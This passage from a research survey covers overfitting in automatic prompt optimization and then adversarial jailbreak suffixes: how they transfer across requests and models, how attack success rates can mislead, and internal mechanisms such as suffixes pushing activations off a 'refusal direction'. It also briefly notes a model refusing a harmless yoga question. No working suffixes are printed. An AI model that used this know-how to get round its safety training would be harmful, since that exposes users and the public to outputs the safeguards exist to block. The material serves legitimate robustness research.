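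Tuning for accuracy alone produced a long question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. It came to 83.3 nats and had a limit of 163%. Its error was lower than the short question's on the search examples, at 8.7%, but higher on the test examples, at 14.1%. The theory would suggest this pattern, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the short question may not really be better.

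Both papers assume that the search and test examples come from the same source, so their limits do not apply to a prompt's performance on a different dataset. Akinwande and colleagues also assume that CLIP was not trained on the search images, which they could not check because its training data is not public.

### What remains on fresh examples

The theory allows a wide range of outcomes, so the loss between validation and test has to be measured. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on tasks in law, mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and privacy. In 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, so about two thirds of the gain remained. GPT-5 also received validation examples as feedback, which may have inflated the validation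 scores.

Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, three did worse on test, each by only one question. A small net change can hide many changed answers. On questions about hearsay evidence, one tuned prompt gained 12 points on validation but lost one question on test, because it corrected eight of the 49 test answers and made nine correct ones wrong.

When Mitra and Mahmud also deliberately gave the optimizer the test examples as feedback, test accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those examples. A long instruction can evidently carry a lot of information about particular examples, unlike the short CLIP prompts that could not fit wrong labels.

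Some loss is likely even if the optimizer never sees the validation examples, because it keeps the candidate with the best score. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how large an improvement luck would produce if none of k candidates were really better than the starting prompt:

expected gain from luck ≈ (σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

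Here n is the number of validation examples, and σ measures how much the difference between the two prompts' scores varies across examples. In one GEPA run, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 0.0181 × 2.10 = 0.038, or 3.8 points. A simulation of the process, which subtracted the average difference and then randomly reversed the signs of the differences, gave a typical gain of 2.6 points.

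The next table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points. The SkillOpt optimizer edits a document of advice placed before the task.

| Optimizer and task | Typical gain from luck | Gain on validation | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

Only GEPA's gain on the mathematics problems was clearly larger than chance would produce, and only that gain largely persisted. This comparison is a rough check. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

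HotpotQA was also the benchmark on which Agrawal and colleagues had their largest gain for GPT-4.1 Mini, from 38 to 69. Their system had to search for the documents, whereas Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the right ones. Given those paragraphs, the newer reasoning models already did well with a one-line prompt, so there was probably little left to gain.

More validation examples seem to help, as the formula suggests. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares loops that used 16 or 256 examples to choose prompts for two classification tasks. With 16, the loops reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on fresh examples changed by −2.2 and 0.0. With 256, they reported gains of 5.4 and 3.3 points, and accuracy on fresh examples rose by 4.3 and 1.8. The original plan had only four runs per setting, and with those alone the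 reduction in overstatement was not statistically significant. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GEPA used 200 validation examples to tune a prompt for detecting fabricated citations with Claude Haiku 4.5. The score rose from 70.0 to 80.0 on those examples and from 70.2 to 76.1 on 831 fresh ones.

Researchers can introduce the same bias when they evaluate an optimizer. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines whether an optimizer tuning a prompt to detect toxic text had discarded better prompts than the one it returned. The candidate with the best test score appeared to beat the returned prompt by 0.021. Choosing the candidate on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other half changed the difference to −0.001.

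A gain that holds on new examples may still have little to do with the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Giummarra and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's higher mathematics score mainly to more answers being complete and in the required format. This helps software extract the answers, but it doesn't mean the model got better at mathematics. For Qwen3.8-27B, however, GEPA raised the share of correct answers from 82.8% to 90.4%, and the researchers found that this gain did reflect more correct solutions.

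Agrawal and colleagues found a clearer case of a quirk that generalizes to new problems, even though it has nothing to do with mathematics. They reversed GEPA's goal and had it add irrelevant trivia to an instruction so that GPT-5 Mini would fail at competition mathematics. The search used problems from 2022 to 2024. On problems from 2025, the resulting instruction cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

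### Narrow rules and harder tasks

An optimizer that learns from individual failures can produce a list of special cases. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an object-counting task. Telling the model to list every item before counting is a broad rule, whereas telling it to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when the question mentions tomatoes.

They call the resulting failure prompt distributional overfitting. For a prompt p and a new distribution D′, they define the generalization gap as:

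Δ(p; D′) = loss on D′ − loss on the training data

Overfitting in this sense occurs when tuning lowers the training loss but widens the gap. This can happen even when the prompt improves on both the training data and the new data. For example, if tuning cuts the error from 20% to 10% on the training data and from 30% to 25% on the new data, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. In practice, the important question is whether the tuned prompt does worse on the new data than an untuned one.

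To discourage narrow rules, Fu and colleagues describe a penalty for length multiplied by narrowness:

penalty = number of tokens × (1 − average share of inputs to which the rules apply)

A 100-token prompt whose rules apply to 90% of inputs on average would have a penalty of 10, while a 300-token prompt whose rules apply to 40% on average would have a penalty of 180. TextReg doesn't calculate this penalty because it can't directly measure how widely a rule applies. Instead, it has a language model discard feedback that concerns only one example and favour recurring corrections. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or become narrower, and if so, it requests a shorter or more general version.

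Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on three-object logic puzzles and school mathematics problems, then tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects and on two other arithmetic datasets, SVAMP and MultiArith. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four models from the paper's results. The plain prompt is an untuned instruction to think step by step, and TextGrad is an earlier optimizer without the penalty.

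| Test task | Plain prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 56.9 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.7 |

TextGrad's prompts lost 2 to 5 points on four of the six tasks but gained on the two tracking tasks. Some individual losses were larger. On logical deduction with five objects, the model Phi-3.5 Mini fell from 57.0% with the plain prompt to 46.1% with TextGrad's. TextReg reached 57.9% there. This 11.8-point improvement over TextGrad is the largest in the paper, but almost all of it recovers what TextGrad had lost. On the tracking tasks, TextReg did much better than both TextGrad and the plain prompt.

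Testing on new three-object puzzles would not have revealed the problem. On the model used for tuning, TextGrad raised accuracy on them from 91.0% to 92.2% for logical deduction and from 84.5% to 89.8% for tracking. TextReg did better than TextGrad on harder puzzles but gained less on these, reaching 91.5% and 86.0%.

The main comparison, however, changes the model as well as the task, because Fu and colleagues tuned the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on other models. On seven-object tracking, TextReg led TextGrad by 10.3 points on Llama 3 8B. When they tuned the prompts on Llama 3 8B itself, the lead shrank to 3.2 points. Much of TextGrad's deficit on that model therefore seems to come from the change of model rather than the harder puzzles.

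The growth of the prompts only partly fits the narrow-rules explanation. Over 12 rounds, TextGrad's prompts for the logic puzzles grew from 41 tokens to 351, while accuracy on the seven-object versions fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. But the prompts had already reached 246 tokens after three rounds, when accuracy was 43.0%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and 47.0%. Brevity alone doesn't explain that higher accuracy, because another optimizer, REVOLVE, ended with even shorter prompts, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%.

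Part of TextReg's advantage can also be gained by simply choosing among more versions of a prompt. TextReg uses about twice as many GPT-4o calls as TextGrad, so Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number by having it write eight versions at each step and keep the best. This raised its average accuracy on the four puzzle tests from 53.3% to 57.9%, compared with 60.2% for TextReg, closing about two thirds of the gap with no rule against length or narrowness. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) suggests a possible reason. On a logic task, choosing among five rewrites improved results significantly, but using validation only to accept or reject a single rewrite did not. The benefit seems to come more from having extra chances to find a good prompt than from blocking bad ones.

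The four models in the main comparison are small and old by current standards. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, TextReg's lead over TextGrad on the puzzles was only 1.0 to 2.2 points.

Tuned instructions can also improve performance on new topics. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes tuning the prompts of a system that researches questions and writes up the results. The search chose among candidate prompts using 24 validation tasks. On 500 test tasks covering 254 topics, none of which had appeared in the search, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the validation tasks, which the paper attributes to choosing prompts based on so few tasks and an unreliable automatic judge.

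## How far adversarial suffixes carry to new requests and new models

An adversarial suffix is an automatically searched string added to the end of a request to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Researchers use these suffixes to test how well safety training holds up. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of transfer. A suffix can work on new requests to the same model, or on a different model with either the original request or a new one.

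### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that made the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request, rather than to give a particular harmful answer, since a model that starts to comply usually continues. The loss was the negative log probability of the agreeing opening, summed over 25 requests and, in some runs, over several models. The opening had to repeat the request because a search for the word "Sure" alone might find a suffix that instructs the model to ignore the request and tell a joke.

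On the models used for the search, the suffixes worked almost as often on new requests as on the search requests. One found on the open chatbot Vicuna-7B worked on all 25 search requests and on 98 of 100 others. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 88% and 84%. If the suffixes had only exploited quirks of the search requests, their success rates would have dropped much more on new ones.

The researchers then tried the suffixes on the commercial chatbots of the time, using 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered. The single suffix came from a search over four open models. The last column counts a request as answered if at least one of several suffixes worked.

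| Model, 2023 version | No suffix | One suffix | Any of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The paper became known for its surprising finding that the suffixes transferred to models not used in the search, although its results for Claude 2 already showed that this transfer had limits. The suffixes may also have overfitted to the search models. Their success on the commercial models rose while the loss was falling quickly, then declined as the search continued and the loss levelled off.

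### A harmless case: answering in German

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) searches for suffixes that make small open models answer English prompts in German. This is much easier to check than whether a model has really complied with a harmful request, which is often hard to judge.

Adding a particular steering vector (a list of numbers) to a model's internal activations makes it answer in German. Akar searched for a suffix that would produce the same activations from text alone, rather than one that would make the answer start with particular words. Each suffix came from a search on 20 prompts. The table shows how often each suffix produced German on those prompts, on 30 new ones, and on related models.

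| Searched on | Search prompts (%) | Fresh prompts (%) | Related models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0 | 73.3 | Gemma-1.1-2B: 65.0; Gemma-2-9B: 5.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.0 | 80.0 | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 95.0; Qwen3-4B: 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0 | 96.7 | Llama-3.2-1B: 95.0 |

The suffixes worked well on new prompts. The drop for Gemma-2-2B, from 18 of 20 prompts to 22 of 30, is small enough to be chance, but the fall to 1 of 20 on Gemma-2-9B is too large to be chance. Akar tested the related models on the search prompts, so those figures measure transfer to a new model but not to new prompts. Each result comes from a single run of the search.

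The larger model, Gemma-2-9B, can answer in German. In another experiment, Akar stopped the search on Gemma-2-2B halfway, had a language model rewrite the suffix as readable text, and resumed the search. The resulting suffixes produced German on all 30 fresh prompts on Gemma-2-9B, whether GPT-5.5 or Llama-3.1-8B did the rewriting. The original suffix must therefore have relied on something specific to Gemma-2-2B. Readable text can ask for German directly, and any of these models will answer in it.

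The same method worked less well when Akar used it against refusals. A classifier counted harmful answers to 22 requests used in the search and 22 new ones. The three suffixes succeeded on 36% to 46% of the search requests and 32% to 59% of the new ones, so they too carried over to new requests. On four of the five related models, however, they succeeded at most 9% of the time, which is about the rate for Akar's four main models with no suffix (4.5% to 13.6%). On the fifth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, they succeeded 32% of the time.

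Rewriting the suffixes as readable text did not help here, and success on the related models was at most 4.5%. This makes sense if rewriting helps by stating the request plainly, because safety training makes a model likely to refuse a plain request to ignore its safety rules, though not a request for German.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the 2023 method on 13 open models. They ran the search three times for each group of source models, using 25 requests, and measured success as the change a suffix made:

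change = max(0, success rate with suffix − success rate without suffix)

The subtraction matters because some models answer harmful requests even without a suffix. Setting negative values to zero can only raise an average, so an average of zero means that none of the three suffixes helped.

The tests began with the groups of source models that had worked in 2023. The suffixes carried to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but not to others, such as OpenChat-3.5-7B. The average change was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. This was a lenient test because it reused the requests from the search.

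Those last three models had all gone through preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons, often made by people, between better and worse answers. Searching for suffixes directly on such models rarely helped. Suffixes found on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 points. Suffixes from these models also failed on other models, but this is weak evidence about transfer, because most of them had not worked on the model they were found on.

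The results were very different for models that had learned to refuse only through fine-tuning on example answers, though many of them looked just as safe at first. For example, Meade and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers, and it gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five benchmarks. Yet the search broke it within a few steps, because it had learned Llama2-7B-Chat's refusals but not its resistance to suffixes.

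On the fine-tuned models, suffixes also generalized to unseen requests from all five benchmarks, including requests for hate speech and questions on controversial topics, which were quite unlike the search requests. For the four models with the most detailed results in the paper, the average change was higher on 25 unseen requests from AdvBench, the dataset used for the search, than on the 25 search requests. It was clearly lower on one other benchmark, though still well above zero.

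These findings limit the 2023 result without contradicting it. Zou and colleagues showed that their search could produce suffixes that carry to many models. Meade and colleagues tested how regularly it does so and included more preference-trained models. They reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. If, say, one search in ten yields a suffix that works widely, presenting only that suffix makes transfer look strong, while averaging over all ten searches makes it look weak, even though both measurements are correct. Meade and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that some suffixes carry to preference-trained models, but conclude that the search does not find them reliably.

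### Weak safety training as an explanation

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) propose a reason for these differences in *AnchorRep*, a paper on a defence against suffixes. They tested how suffixes carry between requests on undefended models by adding 15 suffixes, each found by a search on a single request, to 29 other requests.

The suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time on Mistral-7B (a later passage in the paper gives 58%), 5.3% on Qwen-1.5-14B, and under 1% on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that universality, meaning success across many requests, is "an artifact of insufficient safety training" rather than a basic property of such models.

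The Mistral result is less clear than it looks, because the test does not include a run without a suffix. Several details suggest that Mistral may answer many of these requests with almost any text added:

- The type of request mattered more than where the suffix came from. Success was between 67% and 100% for requests about misinformation, but between 21% and 48% for those about chemical or biological harm.
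- Suffixes from searches that had gone badly, as measured by their final loss, worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for the more successful searches.
- When the researchers stopped a search almost at once, the suffixes still worked on 30% of other requests. The longest search raised this only to 36%.

Wertheizer and colleagues take the last two results as evidence that the search quickly finds a general way to make the model comply, and that further searching just fits the suffix to details of one request. That is possible, but a model that refuses only weakly would produce the same figures. Comparing the suffixes with random ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

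Their tests across 19 models show the same problem more clearly. The next table gives the percentage of requests on which suffixes succeeded, for five of the target models. One column is for suffixes found on the target itself, and the other gives the range for suffixes found on each of the other 18 models.

| Target | Its own suffixes | Suffixes from other models |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 81 | 60–82 |
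| Yi-6B | 67 | 7–28 |
| Qwen | 54 | 0–12 |
| Llama-2 | 23 | 0–1 |
| Llama-3 | 1 | 0–1 |

Suffixes found on Baichuan2 succeeded on none of the requests on Baichuan2 itself but on 73% of them on NeuralChat. Much of the apparent near-perfect transfer to NeuralChat therefore probably reflects that model's own tendency to answer. Success on Yi-6B and Qwen depended heavily on where the suffixes were found, since each model's own suffixes worked far better on it than those from other models.

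Weak safety training could therefore explain why some models score high whatever the suffix. But several other results conflict with it as an explanation of universality, most clearly those on Vicuna. When Wertheizer and colleagues searched directly on each model, they succeeded on 86% of requests on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-3. If weak training were enough to make suffixes universal, suffixes should have carried between requests much more often on Vicuna than on Llama-3, but the rate was under 1% on both.

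Zou and colleagues had found a suffix for Vicuna that worked on 98% of new requests. The difference probably arises because their search used 25 requests together, which favours suffixes that work for all of them, whereas the 15 suffixes in the later test each came from a single request. Those 15 also came from five different models, so many were tested on a new model as well as a new request. The 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat is a further difficulty, since that model did have preference training.

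Even suffixes made for the same model vary widely in how many requests they work on, and the model's safety training cannot explain this variation because it is the same for every suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) reports making 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each by searching on a single request, and testing them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports making 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B Chat and finding one in particular that worked on a wide range of requests.

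The German experiment supports the same conclusion. A single suffix made the model answer most new prompts in German, even though safety training does not discourage answers in German. Universality therefore seems to be a normal result of searching for a behaviour that is the same whatever the prompt. Safety training then affects how hard it is to find a suffix that produces the behaviour at all, which fits the contrast Meade and colleagues found between preference-trained and fine-tuned models.

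### How success rates can mislead

Many of the tests above use AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues created. Its requests are less varied than their number suggests. Meade and colleagues point out that 25 of the original requests contain the word "bomb". If the test requests include near-copies of requests used in the search, success on them is weak evidence that a suffix generalizes. Meade and colleagues therefore used a subset of 50 requests that other researchers had chosen for variety.

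*Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, another common dataset, rely too much on words with openly negative or sensitive meanings. When the researchers removed these words but kept the harmful aim and all the relevant details, earlier conclusions about the safety of 10 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, no longer held.

This is a dataset artifact, because much of the refusal that the datasets seem to measure is caused by how the requests are worded. A suffix found by searching on AdvBench might work by weakening a model's reaction to alarming words, and testing it on new AdvBench requests would not reveal this. Reworded requests would be a better test in principle, but if a model already answers them without a suffix, there is little refusal for the suffix to overcome.

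**The definition of success.** Some studies count an attack as successful if the model's answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot help with that". A model can avoid these phrases and still say nothing harmful. Akar tested a separate suffix for each of 22 requests on Gemma-2-2B. The success rate was 90.9% by phrase matching, but 27.3% by a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers. For an earlier search method that Akar also tested, the rates were 100% and 4.5%.

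Classifiers also make mistakes. Wertheizer and colleagues tested several on 200 harmful answers, 200 refusals or other harmless answers, and 100 pieces of garbled text, which models often produce in response to searched suffixes.

| Classifier | Harmful answers missed (of 200) | Harmless answers flagged (of 200) | Garbled texts flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 89 | 5 | 15 |
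| WildGuard | 63 | 5 | 71 |
| HarmBench-Llama2-13b | 40 | 56 | 13 |

WildGuard on its own would count most garbled text as a successful attack, so Wertheizer and colleagues filtered out such text first. Akar used the HarmBench classifier, which flagged 28% of the harmless answers in this test. Meade and colleagues used an earlier version of LlamaGuard. If that version also missed many harmful answers, some of their low figures may be underestimates. That would not explain why the same classifier detected so many more successes on the fine-tuned models.

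**The best of many attempts.** If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Zou and colleagues drew eight answers from PaLM-2 for each request and counted a success if any of them complied. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of complying, at least one of eight will comply 57% of the time. Their 36.1% for one suffix would correspond to 5.4% per answer if all requests were equally likely to succeed, or to the full 36.1% if PaLM-2 always complied with some requests and never with the others. The published figure does not show where in this range the true per-answer rate lies.

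The same thing happens with several suffixes, as in the last column of the 2023 results. Those figures fairly measure the risk from someone who can keep trying, but they overstate how far any single suffix generalizes. Reporting only the most successful search has a similar effect. When Meade and colleagues searched on two Llama 2 models together, two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers on either model, so a paper that reported only the third would make the method look much more effective. They ask researchers to state how many searches they ran and to test the resulting suffixes on a wide range of models.

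Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, which makes later tests on those companies' closed models hard to interpret. If a suffix fails on one of them, the suffix may never have worked on that model, the company may have trained the model to resist it, or a separate filter may have blocked the request or the answer. Meade and colleagues included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for consistency with earlier work but drew their main conclusions from open models, whose weights anyone can download to repeat the tests.

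## What adversarial suffixes change inside a model

Success rates measure how often a suffix works, but not what it does to the model. A nonsensical-looking suffix that works on requests and models it was never optimized for probably affects something they have in common. Researchers have looked for this by comparing a model's internal activations with and without a suffix. One influential explanation comes from image classification, where the same puzzle arose earlier.

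### Useful features that are easy to flip

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. The same alteration often fools other classifiers too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this happens because classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

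Their definitions assume two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label y:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the label after an opponent has changed the image in the most damaging way allowed:

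E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is a change from a permitted set, such as all changes too small to notice. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust.

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.8 for a feature that measures the shape of an animal's ears and 0.5 for one that measures a faint texture. An attacker can lower the first average by at most 0.1, to 0.7, and the second by 0.9, to −0.4. Ear shape is robust, while the texture is non-robust because it now predicts the wrong class on average. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, because it rewards any feature that predicts the label.

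### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training a classifier on images that look mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class, and change its label to match.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered images and new labels only, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

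One of these training images might look like a dog to a person but have the label "cat". If the alterations only exploited flaws in the first classifier, the second classifier should learn nothing useful about real cats. The table shows the second classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a version of the larger ImageNet dataset.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet version (%) |
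|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible features in that training data consistently indicate the wrong label. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a classifier that relies on what people can see will classify dogs as cats. The new classifier still got 43.7% right.

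The invisible patterns predict labels on new images from the same dataset, which rules out an accident of the training sample. They could still be a dataset artifact, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. The patterns might reflect how someone collected or processed the photographs.

In one of several objections to the paper, Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations might carry faint traces of robust features. When Goh trained a simple classifier on robust features alone, it scored 23.5% with random target classes, well above guessing. With fixed target classes it scored only 6.8%, so such traces cannot explain the 43.7%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern was one of their main reasons for including the fixed version.

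Preetum Nakkiran objected that adversarial examples can also be bugs. He constructed some that did not transfer to other classifiers, and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. They also count it as further evidence that transfer depends on such features. In the original paper, they trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the first classifier.

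In a third objection, Eric Wallace, first author on the universal triggers paper, suggested that the new classifier was in effect copying the old one. He showed that a classifier can also learn from another's ordinary mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying features is what they propose, and that it would not produce good accuracy unless those features were useful on real images. The disagreement seems mostly about how to describe the result.

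The definitions of robust and non-robust features only require a set of permitted changes to the input, such as adding any 20 tokens to the end of a request. The changes don't have to be invisible, so the definitions can apply to text, which has no real equivalent of an invisible change. If a model has an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a suffix can reverse that signal, then the signal is a useful but non-robust feature.

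### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* identifies such a signal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has an activation, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

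r = mean activation for harmful instructions − mean activation for harmless instructions

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then used other instructions to choose the result that controlled refusal best, which they call the refusal direction.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two harmful requests have activations of (4, 5) and (6, 5), with a mean of (5, 5), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 1). The difference is r = (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). To find how far an activation lies along this direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

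- **Average harmful request:** 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7
- **Average harmless request:** 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
- **A harmful request that a suffix has moved from (5, 5) to (3, 1.5):** 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3

The suffix has moved the harmful request most of the way to the harmless average.

The researchers also changed the activations to test whether the direction affects behaviour. Erasing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusal, although the researchers note that it might represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

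They then tested a single suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful instructions. With random suffixes of the same length, added as a control, the activations stayed far along the refusal direction. With the searched suffix, they fell to about the level of harmless instructions, so adding odd text alone did not cause the drop.

The model's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, are part of the explanation. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew heavily on the instruction. When the searched suffix was added, they drew more on it and contributed much less to refusal.

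A result from one suffix on one model is weak evidence for a general mechanism. The paper also cites earlier work that measured a model's representation of harmfulness and found that adversarial suffixes left it largely unchanged. Both findings could be correct if a model can still represent a request as harmful while becoming less likely to refuse it.

### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

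*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports a much larger test, with 100 harmful requests and four models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, the researchers ran 100 searches on every request, producing 10,000 suffixes. They tested each suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful, and a human check of 2,000 answers agreed with it 98.65% of the time.

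To test whether suffixes transfer mainly between similar requests, the researchers measured similarity in two ways, using each model's activations and a separate program that compares sentence meanings. They also measured each suffix's push, meaning how far it moved a request back along the refusal direction. In the two-number example, the push is 7 − 3 = 4.

They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success change with each measure. The regression accounts for some requests being easier to attack and some suffixes being stronger in general. The table converts the published coefficients into the factor by which the odds of success rise when a measure increases by one standard deviation. The similarity figures use the models' own activations, which predicted transfer better than the separate program did.

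| Model | Similarity: change in odds | Push: change in odds | Variance explained by similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | × 1.9 | × 13 | 4.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | × 1.1 | × 18 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | × 1.9 | × 35 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | × 1.3 | × 3.6 | 0.8 |

If a suffix had a 1% chance of success on Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger would correspond to a chance of about 12%, compared with about 2% for a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity.

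The researchers also combined push with two other measures: how far the request lay along the refusal direction without the suffix, and how far the suffix moved it in all other directions. Together, the three measures explained 69% of the variance for Qwen, 50% for Vicuna, 59% for Llama 2 and 19% for Llama 3.2. Push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request's starting position mattered more. Movement in other directions had smaller effects, positive for two models and negative for the other two.

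These results suggest that the suffixes exploit something in the model rather than something specific to the request used in the search. A suffix that relied on the topic or wording of that request should have worked much better on similar requests. Some suffixes failed on their own request but succeeded on others. Push, by contrast, depends on a direction calculated from many harmful and harmless requests, and it predicted success in all four models.

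However, the 100 requests all came from one benchmark, so they may share artifacts that comparing them cannot reveal. The refusal direction, calculated as the difference between the averages, may also partly reflect the alarming words common in such datasets. Recalculating it from harmful requests written in neutral language would help test this.

The link between push and success is also only a correlation. The researchers measured push just before the model began its answer, on the same request-suffix pair whose success they were predicting. A large push may therefore be little more than an early sign that the model is about to comply. The correlation does not explain why one suffix produces a large push and another doesn't.

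The experiments that erased or added the refusal direction show that it affects behaviour, but not that suffixes work mainly through it. A more direct test would restore the lost part of the activation with the suffix present and check whether the model refuses again. In a small experiment that varied the wording of requests, versions further along the refusal direction were harder to attack, as expected, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2).

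The evidence is weaker for transfer between models. Push also predicted whether suffixes from Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen. For suffixes moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no measure had a statistically significant effect, probably because so few of them worked.

### Features that suffixes have in common

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation in more detail than a single direction does. It is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a dictionary. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts. The dictionary typically has about 16 times as many features as the activation has numbers.

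Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the features that suffixes from different models activated most strongly. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two suffixes each activate ten features and share five of them, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. If they share two, it is 2/18, or 0.11.

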